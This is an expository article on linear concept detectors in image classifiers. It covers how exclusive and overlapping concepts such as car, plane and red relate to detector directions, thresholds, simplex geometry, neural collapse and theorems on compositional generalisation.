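# Linear concept detectors in image classifiers, and the problem of exclusive and overlapping concepts

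## Concept detectors and the ways concepts can relate

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "fire engine" or "living room". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each compute new numbers from those in the layer below. Training on large collections of pictures sets how each layer does this. Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers in the middle layers, so interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. Some look for human concepts, such as wheels, fur, sky or the colour red. A linear concept detector is one of the simplest tools for finding them. It consists of a direction in the space of a layer's numbers and a threshold, and it gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a patch of the picture shows the concept.

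Researchers usually build many detectors for the same layer, often hundreds, and their outputs must be consistent with each other. A patch that shows a car does not show a plane, so the car and plane detectors should not both be positive. But a car can be red, so the car and red detectors can both be positive. Researchers commonly give each patch or each detector exactly one concept name (a single-label interpretation), which works for exclusive concepts like car and plane but fails for overlapping ones like car and red.

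### From a picture to a grid of vectors

A convolutional layer, the building block of most networks in this literature, applies the same D filters at every position of the layer below, and each filter yields one number per position. The output is an H × W × D block of numbers, which forms a coarse grid over the picture, H cells high and W cells wide, with a list of D numbers in each cell. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, treat each list, called a patch embedding, as a point in D-dimensional space. In ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, the last grid for a 224 by 224 pixel picture has 7 by 7 cells with 2,048 numbers each.

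A cell's embedding can depend on much more of the image than the word "patch" suggests. Neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart, but a cell's receptive field, the region of the input that feeds it, is 483 pixels wide in ResNet-50, according to the figures that Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) published with *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. That is wider than the whole image, so the embedding of a cell on a car door can carry information about the sky above the car.

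Vision transformers, the other main family, produce a similar grid. They cut the picture into fixed-size squares, turn each square into a vector with one linear map, and then repeatedly mix the vectors. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies DINOv2, a transformer that learned from pictures without labels. The version used in the paper produces 261 vectors per picture, each with 768 numbers. A few of these vectors don't correspond to any particular place in the image. Detectors work on these vectors in the same way.

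### A direction and a threshold

A concept detector has a direction w, which is a list of D numbers, and a threshold b. For a patch embedding x it answers yes when

w · x − b > 0,

where w · x is the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The points where w · x equals b form a hyperplane, a flat boundary that cuts the space in two, and w points straight out of it towards the yes side. Applying the rule to all 49 cells of the ResNet grid gives 49 answers. Enlarged to the size of the picture, they form a mask over the places where the detector found its concept. Many papers use a soft version that passes w · x − b through a sigmoid, a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and equals one half exactly on the boundary.

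In an imaginary layer with only two numbers per cell, suppose the car detector has direction (1, 0), the red detector has direction (0, 1), and both have a threshold of 0.5. A patch with embedding (0.9, 0.8) scores 0.9 for car and 0.8 for red, so both detectors return a positive result. For a patch at (0.9, 0.1), only the car detector does. Each detector compares its own projection with its own threshold, and nothing in the rule makes a positive result from one detector prevent a positive result from another.

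The best-known method for finding w comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. An analyst collects pictures that show a concept, such as striped objects (only 30 in some of their experiments), and a second set of random pictures. The analyst then records the network's activations for both sets at one layer and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the vector perpendicular to the hyperplane that separates the two sets. The classifier rarely separates them perfectly, and Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, put its usual accuracy at 80 to 95 percent.

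The original CAV classifies a whole image, whereas a patch detector classifies each patch separately. Kim and colleagues flatten the whole layer into a single vector before training, so on ResNet-50's last grid a CAV would have 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 entries and return one answer per image. It can also give different weights to different positions, which Nicolson and colleagues use to build CAVs for stripes on the left or right of the image. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (2018) is a closer precedent for a patch detector. In it, Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained one classifier for each of 660 objects and parts and applied it at every cell of the grid.

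### Five detectors on two pictures

Doumanoglou and colleagues explain the interplay of detectors with five concepts (car, plane, sky, red and white) and two photographs, one of a red car and one of a white plane. Suppose that all five detectors work perfectly. Their answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, would look like this on a few patches one might pick from such photographs:

| Patch | car | plane | sky | red | white |
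|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door of the red car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| black tyre of the same car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fuselage of the white plane | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| clear blue sky | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| white cloud | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| grey road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An exclusive group is a set of concepts of which at most one can be true of the same patch. Car, plane and sky form one such group, and red and white form another. No row has more than one yes within a group, but the rows for the door, the fuselage and the cloud each have two yeses in total.

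Doumanoglou and colleagues generalise from this example to interpretable bases, their term for sets of detector directions that serve as new coordinates for the layer, with one concept per coordinate. They write that projecting an embedding onto such a basis and applying the thresholds gives "sparse one-hot representations". One-hot normally means that exactly one entry is 1, which is true of the car group (1, 0, 0) and the colour group (1, 0) separately, but not of the five answers for the car door taken together.

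Five unconstrained yes/no answers allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns. The exclusive groups reduce these to 12, because the car group has four possible outcomes (car, plane, sky or none of them) and the colour group has three. Of the 12 patterns, one has no yes, five have one and six have two. A strictly one-hot vector could represent only the five with a single yes. With more groups, such as materials, textures or parts, there can be as many yeses as groups.

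### Four relations between concepts

Deng, Ding and colleagues (2014), in *Large-Scale Object Classification using Label Relation Graphs*, developed a notation for such constraints. They treat each label as a set of things and ask which combinations of yes-or-no answers are legal for one object. If two labels exclude each other, like dog and cat, an object cannot be both. If one label contains the other, as dog contains husky, an object cannot be a husky without being a dog. All other pairs overlap, which means all four combinations are legal. For example, a husky may or may not be a puppy. In the five-detector example, four of the ten pairs exclude each other (car–plane, car–sky, plane–sky, red–white) and the other six overlap.

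Independence is a stronger condition than overlap. Car and red are independent if a patch that shows a car is as likely to be red as one that doesn't, or P(car and red) = P(car) × P(red). Fire engine and red overlap but are not independent. Exclusive concepts that both occur cannot be independent, since a patch that shows a plane cannot show a car. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that concepts from different exclusive groups are either independent or positively correlated, though they admit that this is slightly informal. It also leaves out concepts that overlap but are negatively correlated. Pink and car may be an example, since pink cars exist but pink is probably rarer on cars than elsewhere.

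Concepts can also be related as part and whole. A patch on a car's wheel is also a patch of the car, but most patches of the car are not on a wheel. Two parts of the same car, such as the wheel and the door, exclude each other. Whether a part implies the whole depends on how the concept is defined. "Car wheel" implies "car", but "wheel" does not, because bicycles also have wheels. Doumanoglou and colleagues state that their method does not handle part-whole pairs.

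With a kind-of pair such as car and vehicle, every car patch is a vehicle patch and no exceptions arise. For a single patch this gives the same table of legal answers as car wheel and car: the narrower concept never gets a yes without the broader one. Yes/no answers on patches therefore cannot separate parts from kinds, and a 2026 method illustrates the point. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, broke the patch embeddings of the vision model CLIP into 8,192 learned concepts and then looked for parents among them. For concepts i and j they computed

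C(i, j) = (total strength of j on patches where i is active too) / (total strength of j on all patches),

and made i a parent of j when the ratio passed a cutoff. Both "leatherback turtle", a kind of turtle, and "turtle shell", a part of one, count as children of "turtle" under this scheme.

Whether turtle and turtle shell are exclusive depends on whether the unit is a whole object or an image patch. A leatherback, taken as a whole object, is a turtle, while a shell is not. Since no single object is both, the two concepts would be exclusive by the object-level test of Deng and colleagues, but they very often occur together in a patch.

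### Exclusive in what unit?

Car and sky are exclusive concepts for patches but compatible for images, because no patch well inside a car shows sky, while an ordinary street photograph contains both. A CAV in the original whole-layer form classifies a whole image, so there is no reason to expect only one of the car and sky CAVs to detect its concept in a given image. Wittenmayer and colleagues needed to use patches for a related reason. Cows and fields appear in the same images so often that, if the method had counted over whole images, it might have made one the parent of the other.

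Philosophers noticed the same dependence long before neural networks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinates vs. Determinables*, the logician W. E. Johnson held in 1921 that two values of one quality, such as two colours, cannot both belong to exactly the same entire part of an object. The words "exactly" and "entire" are necessary because a chessboard is both black and white, as is any region of it larger than a square.

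A grid cell of a late layer is often larger than that. At a spacing of 32 pixels, each cell covers about a thousand pixels, and a cell on the roofline of a car can be half car and half sky, so a car detector and a sky detector would both be correct to respond there. Annotations tend to hide this overlap. Zhou and colleagues shrank their hand-drawn concept masks to the size of the grid by nearest-neighbour sampling, which copies the labels of one pixel into the whole cell. If that pixel lies on the car, the roofline cell is labelled car and not sky, and a sky detector that responds to the upper half of the cell counts as wrong. Their annotations put several labels on a single pixel, so they still found several concepts in many cells and therefore trained each classifier independently of the others.

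### Four senses of "mutually exclusive"

The passage about the red car and white plane starts with a fact about concepts (a car patch is not a plane) and then gives a fact about classifiers (only one of them responds). A later part of the same paper addresses whether exclusivity also shows in the geometry of the directions. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. Exclusivity can also apply to the annotations, which come between the concepts and the classifiers.

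Some concepts exclude each other by logic, or nearly so, because of what the words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* gives the example that nothing can be uniformly red and uniformly blue at the same time, whereas red and round are compatible. Exclusion between object names is less strict. "Car" and "plane" exclude each other because of how people sort vehicles, and a working flying car would be hard to classify.

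Annotations can be stricter or looser than the meanings of the concepts they label. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced Broden, a collection of annotated photographs for testing detectors. Broden gives every pixel exactly one of eleven colour names, so a maroon pixel between red and brown is labelled as only one of them. But a pixel can have labels from several categories. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to the full image, so even a pixel of sky counts as street in a photograph with the scene label "street". Labels can also be exclusive because of how the vocabulary was chosen. Deng and colleagues point out that the organisers of the ImageNet challenges, on which many of these networks trained, selected the labels to be mutually exclusive.

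Whether the detectors' answers exclude each other has to be measured, and the result depends heavily on the thresholds. If every threshold b is high enough, almost no patch gets two yeses, whatever the concepts are. Bau and colleagues set the threshold for each unit (a single channel of the layer) so that the unit exceeds it at only 0.5 percent of positions. Two statistically unrelated units would then both exceed their thresholds at about 25 positions in a million. A low count of double yeses at such thresholds is evidence of exclusion only if it is clearly below this chance rate. Conversely, separately trained classifiers can return yes for both dog and cat, since nothing in the procedure prevents it.

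If angles reflected exclusivity, the directions of exclusive concepts would be more than 90 degrees apart. Concepts that are exclusive in meaning don't always have such directions. Kim and colleagues mention brown hair and black hair as related concepts whose CAVs are often far from perpendicular, and they treat that closeness as natural. One possible explanation is that the concepts share parts. In an example from *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), one collage contains a truck where the other contains a car. Masking the truck made the collages less similar in the model's representation, apparently because trucks and cars both have wheels, windows and a chassis. So the embeddings of two concepts can have a lot in common even if their names are exclusive.

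### What one name leaves out

The labels "red" and "car" are both true of the red car door, so a rule that permits only one discards something the detectors found. The label "car" alone doesn't distinguish the door from that of a white car, and "red" alone doesn't distinguish it from a tomato.

Detectors can likewise be given one name when they respond to several concepts. Bau and colleagues note that one unit may detect several concepts, but they count it only under the top-ranked one. According to Nicolson and colleagues, calling a CAV "red" or "striped" assumes that the label completely and accurately describes what the vector encodes, when the vector may encode both red and striped.

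A handful of concepts is probably enough to describe an image patch. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) assume that a patch generally holds only a few labels out of a larger set. Wittenmayer and colleagues allow 12 active concepts per patch out of 8,192, and Fel and colleagues allow 8 out of 32,000. The researchers chose these limits, so they do not measure how many concepts a patch really has. Still, with 8 active concepts the DINOv2 dictionary accounts for more than 88 percent of the variance in the embeddings, so a few concepts per patch seems a more reasonable estimate than one. Fel and colleagues give the example of a single embedding that represents a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures.

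The arithmetic of forced choice makes the loss concrete. Softmax, the usual formula for picking one label out of many, turns scores into probabilities that share a fixed total. In the version of Deng and colleagues, which reserves a place for "none of the above", the probability of label i with score f(i) is

exp(f(i)) / (1 + sum of exp(f(j)) over all labels j).

If the car door scores 3 for car and red, and −3 for plane, sky and white, one softmax over all five labels assigns about 0.498 each to car and red. With a cutoff of one half, the patch is classified as neither. Two softmaxes over the same scores, one for the objects and one for the colours, assign more than 0.99 to each. The only extra requirement is knowing in advance which concepts belong to the same group.

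## The directions that exclusive and overlapping concepts need, in theory

Doumanoglou and colleagues argue that the angle between two detectors should depend on whether their concepts are independent, exclusive or positively correlated. If so, exclusive groups could to some extent be identified from the detectors' directions, without being known in advance. This matters in practice for their own method, which finds detectors without labels and forces all their directions to be perpendicular.

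### From correlations to angles

Suppose that the concepts car and red are independent. If their directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving an embedding along the car direction also raises its red score, and the red detector will label some patches red just because they show a car. If the angle is more than 90 degrees, moving along the car direction lowers the red score. In both cases the detectors depend on each other even though the concepts are independent. Doumanoglou and colleagues conclude that independent concepts need perpendicular directions. They acknowledge that the dependence may come from a bias in the network's own weights, but in that case the network has not separated the two concepts linearly.

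Exclusive concepts such as car and plane are negatively correlated, so Doumanoglou and colleagues think their directions could be more than 90 degrees apart. Positively correlated concepts, such as car and car door, would need directions less than 90 degrees apart, so the researchers' perpendicular basis cannot handle parts and wholes.

The step from correlation to angle is exact under one condition. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the embeddings, which records how strongly each pair of the D numbers varies together. The scores w · x and v · x then have the correlation

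wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv).

If the embeddings vary equally in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and this expression is the cosine of the angle between w and v. If they don't, perpendicular directions can give strongly correlated scores. Whitening, a linear transformation of the embeddings, makes their variance equal in all directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues only rescale each detector's scores to a common variance, which does not change the correlations between detectors.

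Even where the condition holds, exclusivity may have little effect on the angle between two concepts' directions. If two exclusive concepts are present in fractions p and q of all patches, the correlation between their correct yes/no answers is −√(pq / ((1 − p)(1 − q))). For two concepts that each cover 5 percent of patches, that is about −0.05. If their scores had the same correlation, the directions would be 93 degrees apart, which is hard to distinguish from the 90 degrees expected for independent concepts. Two concepts that split all patches evenly between them have a correlation of −1, and their directions would be 180 degrees apart.

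### How far apart exclusive directions can stand

In a larger group, the angles between directions are limited because each direction has to point away from all the others. The Tammes problem is to spread directions so that the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. Doumanoglou and colleagues solved it approximately by gradient descent for various numbers of directions and dimensions, and found that beyond 64 directions, the best arrangement has directions close to perpendicular to each other.

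As long as the directions don't outnumber the dimensions, which was true in all their cases, there is also an exact answer. Take n directions of length 1 and let c be the average cosine over all pairs. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative, so

0 ≤ n + n(n − 1)c, and therefore c ≥ −1/(n − 1).

The closest pair of the n directions has a cosine at least as large as the average, so the angle between them is at most arccos(−1/(n − 1)). The angle reaches this bound when the directions sum to zero and all pairs are equally far apart. The directions then point to the corners of a regular simplex, which is a line segment for n = 2, an equilateral triangle for n = 3 and a regular tetrahedron for n = 4. In general, the simplex spans n − 1 dimensions.

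| Exclusive directions | Cosine of each pair | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° |
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° |
| 4 | −0.33 | 109.5° |
| 11 (the colours in Broden) | −0.1 | 95.7° |
| 65 | −0.016 | 90.9° |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 90.06° |

These cosines match the correlations between n equally common concepts when exactly one of them is true of every patch, because the formula above with p = q = 1/n also gives −1/(n − 1). So a simplex can represent exactly as much negative correlation as such a group has.

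With more than D + 1 directions in D dimensions, the smallest angle between any two cannot exceed 90 degrees. To prove this, suppose D + 2 directions all had negative inner products with each other, so that every angle exceeded 90 degrees. There are at least two independent ways to combine them into the zero vector, and mixing the two gives a combination whose coefficients sum to zero, with some positive and some negative. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation makes both sides equal to the same vector u, so the inner product of the two sides is the squared length of u. But every term in that product is negative, which is impossible for a squared length.

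This second limit rarely matters for a single group, since the last grid of ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions, which leaves room for 2,049 directions. Group size matters more. Doumanoglou and colleagues get nearly perpendicular directions because they spread all of them at once, as if every concept excluded every other. In the example with five detectors, car, plane and sky could point 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, with red and white pointing opposite ways along a third, perpendicular dimension. Directions from different groups would then be perpendicular, and the five detectors would use three dimensions. A fully perpendicular basis uses five, and it puts red and white at 90 degrees when they could be at 180. Such a basis is a good approximation for groups of dozens of concepts but a poor one for pairs and triples.

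### Wide angles do not keep detectors apart

Unless two detectors point in exactly opposite directions, their yes regions overlap, so geometry alone can't stop both from returning yes. For example, suppose a car detector points along (1, 0), a plane detector points along (−0.5, 0.87), which is 120 degrees away, and both have a threshold of 0.5. An embedding at (1, 2) scores 1 for car and about 1.2 for plane, so both return yes.

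The same holds for larger sets. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the detectors' directions, so that Wx lists their scores on x. If the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, then Wx = s has a solution for every list of scores s, including one in which every score is above its threshold. Perpendicular directions are linearly independent, so a perpendicular basis always has a point where every detector returns yes. The n directions of a simplex sum to zero, so their scores do too. The scores therefore cannot all exceed positive thresholds at once, although any n − 1 of them can.

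Whether two detectors are exclusive therefore depends on which embeddings pictures produce. The car and plane detectors are exclusive if no picture has an embedding in the region where both respond, which is possible at almost any angle between their directions. For example, a layer with two numbers per cell could give patches of the eleven Broden colours embeddings equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, and each colour's detector could use that colour's embedding as its direction. Neighbouring directions would be only 33 degrees apart, but a patch would score 1 on its own colour's detector and at most 0.84 on any other. With thresholds of 0.9, exactly one detector would respond to each patch.

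The wider angles of a simplex give a larger margin. With eleven directions in a simplex, the right colour would score 1 and each of the others −0.1, a gap of 1.1 compared with 0.16 on the circle. Spreading the directions out would therefore help a network tell exclusive concepts apart when embeddings are noisy, although it isn't required.

### Writing directions and reading directions

The argument that car and red must be perpendicular has a different kind of gap, because "the direction of a concept" can mean two directions that need not be equal. The writing direction of red is the direction in which an embedding moves when a patch shows more red. The reading direction is the detector's w, onto which the detector projects the embedding to measure red.

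Suppose the concept "car" has the writing direction (1, 0) and "red" has (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart. Each concept adds its writing direction to the embedding when it is present. A white car then has the embedding (1, 0), a tomato has (0.6, 0.8), and a red car has their sum, (1.6, 0.8).

| Patch | Embedding | Red score along (0.6, 0.8) | Red score along (0, 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| white car | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |
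| tomato | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |
| red car | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 |

A detector that reads red along its writing direction gives the white car a score of 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would wrongly classify the car as red. Reading along (0, 1.25) gives 0 for the white car and 1 for both red things. Concepts can therefore be read without interference even if their writing directions are not perpendicular. A reading direction only has to be perpendicular to the writing directions of the *other* concepts, and one exists for every concept as long as the writing directions are linearly independent. The requirement of Doumanoglou and colleagues follows only if each concept must use the same direction for reading and writing.

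The clean reading direction for car is (1, −0.75), which gives 1 for both the white car and the red car and 0 for the tomato. It makes an angle of 127 degrees with the clean reading direction for red. Car and red can be fully independent here, with detectors that make no mistakes, and their directions are still further apart than those of three exclusive concepts in a simplex. An angle above 90 degrees between two detectors therefore does not prove that their concepts exclude each other.

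Reading a concept cleanly makes its score noisier when the writing directions are not perpendicular. Embeddings also vary for reasons unrelated to either concept, and if this noise has strength σ in every direction, a reading direction of length L adds noise of strength Lσ to the score. The vector (0, 1.25) has length 1.25, so its score is 25 percent noisier than with perpendicular writing directions, where the reading direction has length 1. For two writing directions of length 1 at an angle θ, the reading direction has length 1/sin θ, which is 5.8 at 10 degrees.

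When there are more concepts than dimensions, their writing directions cannot be linearly independent, so the concepts cannot all be read exactly without interference from one another. The 32,000 concepts that Fel and colleagues used for DINOv2 share 768 dimensions, so some of them must affect each other's scores. In practice, an analyst also has to estimate the writing directions from data, as a later section explains.

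### What training on labels produces

So far this only says which arrangements would work. Training decides which one a network ends up with, and the case that researchers understand best is the one where every image has a single label. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes what happens when training continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly. It concerns the last layer before the output, where each image has a single embedding. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists the four parts of the phenomenon:

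- The embeddings of all images in a class shrink towards the mean of the class.
- The class means, measured from the average of all classes, become equally long and equally far apart.
- The weight vector of each class in the final classifier lines up with the mean of that class.
- The classifier in effect picks the class whose mean is nearest.

After the average embedding is subtracted, the cosine between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1) for C classes, so the means form a simplex. Networks thus approach the widest possible spread for classes that their labels treat as exclusive, though with 1,000 classes the angle is only 0.06 degrees more than perpendicular. Subtracting the average matters because many layers end in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and two embeddings without negative entries cannot be more than 90 degrees apart when measured from the origin.

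When there are too many classes for a simplex, the Tammes problem applies again. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) describes a generalised hypothesis in which the classes spread over a sphere, as far apart as possible.

Neural collapse gives the angle argument only limited support, because it concerns classes and whole images, while most concept detectors are applied to patches and detect things that were never labels. Detectors for overlapping concepts also need the variation within classes that collapse removes, so they can work only where the collapse is partial. If it were complete, a red fire engine and a yellow one would have identical embeddings because they have the same class label, and no detector in that layer could tell the colours apart.

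Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss*, extended the theory to images with several labels. The pick-all-label loss applies a softmax over all labels and sums the penalty −log p over the labels that the image has. For an image with two labels, the loss is lowest when each has a probability of one half, which gives a minimum of 2 log 2, or about 1.39.

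For the proof, Li and colleagues treat the embeddings as free variables, as if the network could place each image wherever it liked. They also assume at least K − 1 dimensions for K labels, and that all label combinations of the same size are equally common. Under these assumptions every optimum has the same form. The weight vectors w₁, …, w_K of the labels form a simplex, an image with the single label k has an embedding along w_k, and an image with a set S of m labels has the embedding

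h = C_m × (sum of w_k over the labels k in S),

where the constant C_m depends only on m. An image of a bird and a cat thus lies halfway between the bird and cat directions. If dog is the only other label, the three vectors sum to zero and the embedding points directly away from dog.

Trained networks behaved as the theory predicted. Li and colleagues used composites of handwritten digits (MNIST) and of small photographs (CIFAR-10), with up to two labels each, and photographs of house numbers. They measured the angle between the mean embedding for a pair of labels and the sum of the two single-label means, relative to the average angle when pair means and sums were matched in every possible way, correctly or not. This relative angle fell towards zero during training in all four architectures tried on the composites.

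The labels' directions do not depend on whether the labels occur together. In the theorem, every pair of labels occurs together, so no pair is exclusive, yet all the directions are more than 90 degrees apart, as they are for exclusive classes. In one experiment, Li and colleagues left one two-label combination out of the digit data, so that those two labels never occurred together, and the single-label embeddings still formed a simplex. The angles seem to come from the softmax, whose outputs have a fixed total, so one label's output can rise only if others fall, even when the labels are compatible. Someone who used these angles to identify exclusive groups would put all the labels into one group.

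Real labels are imbalanced, and sky and cloud occur together far more often than sky and sofa. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Label Imbalance Shapes Geometry*, prove that plain averaging is a special case. When labels are correlated or some are rarer than others, the embedding of an image with several labels is a weighted combination whose weights depend on how often each label occurs. They have so far tested this only on synthetic label distributions.

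Ma and colleagues' analysis centers on a number κ, which measures how much the label data vary along the contrast between labels that varies least. It is zero if, for example, images with two labels only ever have labels 1 and 2 or labels 3 and 4. Labels 1 and 2 then always occur together in these images, so the images contain no information that would separate the two concepts, whatever directions the network uses. (They give this example but say that the contrast between the two pairs is the one without variation. It is actually the contrast within a pair.)

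Imbalance can affect exclusive classes too. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work on "minority collapse", in which the embeddings and weight vectors of rare classes become indistinguishable when the imbalance is extreme. The angle between the vectors of two rare classes is then zero, even if the classes exclude each other.

### A theorem about new combinations

Neural collapse describes what a particular loss leads to. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, instead ask what embeddings must look like if a model can recognise familiar concepts in combinations missing from its training data, such as a person sitting on a cat.

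In this setup, each image has k attributes, such as object and colour, each with n possible values. An attribute is an exclusive group, meaning exactly one of its values is always true. Values of different attributes overlap freely, so there are nᵏ combinations. A linear readout computes a score for every value and picks the highest within each attribute.

Uselis and colleagues make three assumptions. Divisibility means that the readout assigns some region of the embedding space to every combination. Transferability means that a readout trained on any permitted subset of the combinations classifies every combination correctly. Stability, the most demanding assumption, means that readouts trained on different permitted subsets give the same probabilities for every input.

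The theorem covers k attributes with two values each, and readouts trained by gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss. The permitted subsets are either all those with 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half, or those that consist of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single attribute. Under these conditions, each embedding is a sum of k vectors, one for the value of each attribute, and the difference between the two vectors for one attribute is perpendicular to the same difference for any other attribute. For example, if one attribute is car or plane and the other is red or white, the four embeddings form a rectangle.

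The proof uses the fact that gradient descent on separable data approaches the max-margin boundary, the flat boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest points on both sides. It runs as follows:

1. By stability, the boundary between red and white is the same for every permitted subset.
2. Choose a subset in which the red car is the only red item. A max-margin boundary always has a nearest point on each side at exactly the margin distance, so the red car must lie at that distance. One can choose such a subset for every combination, so all red items are equally far from the boundary, and so are all white ones. The colour score depends on nothing but colour.
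3. The boundary is perpendicular to the shortest line between the two sides. Uselis and colleagues show that this line connects two items that differ only in colour. Going from white to red therefore adds the same vector to every embedding, which makes the embeddings additive.
4. Going from car to plane must leave the colour score unchanged, so that step is perpendicular to the colour vector.

This result is consistent with the example with writing directions 53 degrees apart. A clean reading direction exists there, but a classifier trained on only some of the combinations may not find it. Suppose an item that is neither red nor a car is at (0, 0), and a red detector is trained on this item, the white car at (1, 0) and the red car at (1.6, 0.8). The red car is the only red item, and the white car is the nearest point on the other side. The max-margin boundary lies halfway between them, with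 the reading direction (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 1.1. The tomato scores 1.0, so the detector classifies it as not red. If the tomato replaces the red car in the training data, the boundary is horizontal and classifies all four items correctly. When the writing directions are perpendicular, both training sets lead to the same boundary.

The case for perpendicular directions is therefore stronger than in the original argument. Perpendicular writing directions keep noise low and let a simple classifier find the right reading direction from incomplete data. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that training on any of the permitted subsets is enough when embeddings are additive and their differences are perpendicular.

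The theorem's relevance to real networks depends on stability, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealisation. They construct embeddings that lack stability and are not sums of parts, yet that a linear readout classifies perfectly. They also keep the network fixed and retrain only the readout, whereas in practice the network itself is trained on a single dataset.

The theorem doesn't constrain the values within one attribute, so it doesn't determine how far apart red and blue should be. A separate result shows that the minimum number of dimensions for k attributes is k, regardless of how many values each attribute has. Each attribute needs at least one boundary, and k boundaries in fewer than k dimensions cut the space into fewer than 2ᵏ regions. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three yes/no attributes have eight combinations.

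One dimension per attribute is enough because the readout compares scores. Eleven colours could sit at positions 1 to 11 along a line. If the score for colour j at position x is 2jx − j², the nearest colour always has the highest score. Threshold detectors would not work here, because a single threshold on a line can separate one end from the rest but cannot isolate a colour in the middle. Uselis and colleagues also consider a stricter requirement, that each score takes one fixed value on a match and another on a mismatch. This raises the minimum to 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions for k attributes with n values each. Two attributes with eleven values each then need 21 dimensions, compared with two when the readout compares scores. Each attribute adds n − 1 dimensions, the same number that a simplex with n vertices occupies.

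### How closely trained models fit

Uselis and colleagues then checked for both properties in the CLIP and SigLIP model families, which learned from pictures with captions, and the DINO family, which learned from pictures alone. The main test pictures show computer-generated animals in different settings, simple shapes, and photographed objects in different positions, and they cover all combinations of a few attributes. For each value of an attribute, such as one background, they averaged the embeddings of all pictures with that value, then rebuilt each picture's embedding as a sum of these averages.

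The sums accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in the embeddings (an R² of 0.4 to 0.6), after whitening and removing directions irrelevant to the attributes. A random baseline had an R² of 0.12 to 0.42, and every model scored higher than the baseline on every dataset. Models with a higher R² also recognised attributes more accurately in combinations that were absent from their readouts' training data. That correlation fits the theory, but around half of the variance is not additive, so the models are far from the ideal.

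To measure angles, they computed the average absolute cosine between the directions of different values, each taken from the mean of its attribute:

| | Same attribute | Different attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | about 0.53 to 0.55 | about 0.09 to 0.12 |
| Untrained network | | 0.32 |

Directions from different attributes are close to perpendicular, since a cosine of 0.1 corresponds to 84 degrees. Training clearly causes this, given the figure for the untrained network. The directions are still less perpendicular than pairs of random directions in an unconstrained 768-dimensional space, which have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. Some dependence between attributes therefore remains, even though the test pictures combine the attributes evenly.

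The figures for the same attribute don't show whether exclusive concepts are more than 90 degrees apart, because an absolute cosine of 0.5 can mean 60 degrees or 120. But they make a simplex unlikely for attributes with many values, since ten values in a simplex would have an absolute cosine of 0.11. The number of dimensions is also evidence against a simplex. The six sizes of the simple shapes lie almost entirely along one line, and ten vertical positions in the photographs take up four dimensions. Attributes without a natural order, such as the kind of animal, take up more. For sizes and positions, the directions in trained models are therefore closer to the line of values that the theory permits than to the maximum spread of the Tammes problem.

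The theory above covers only the case of one embedding per picture. Later sections use measured angles to examine whether the directions of patch detectors behave similarly.

### Kinds of things

Doumanoglou and colleagues left out positively correlated concepts, such as dog and mammal. A perpendicular arrangement is possible for these too. Park, Choe and colleagues proposed in 2024 that, in language models, the vector for dog is the vector for mammal plus a difference vector that is perpendicular to the mammal vector.

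Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in 25 vision models and 19 language models in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They represented each concept by the average embedding of its members and took the kind-of relations from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The cosine between a concept and its parent averaged about 0.72, so the two were far from perpendicular. But the concept minus its parent was roughly perpendicular to the parent, with a cosine of about 0. When two siblings each had their parent subtracted, as in dog minus mammal and cat minus mammal, the cosine between the results averaged about −0.30, or 107 degrees. The pattern held in every layer.

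These numbers may explain why exclusive concepts often have similar directions, as with the CAVs for brown hair and black hair that Kim and colleagues mentioned. If the vector for mammal has length 1, a cosine of 0.72 makes each child vector 1.39 long and its difference from the mammal vector 0.96 long. Two siblings with these values have a cosine of 0.37, or an angle of 68 degrees. Their exclusivity shows in the angle between them only after one subtracts the mammal vector from both.

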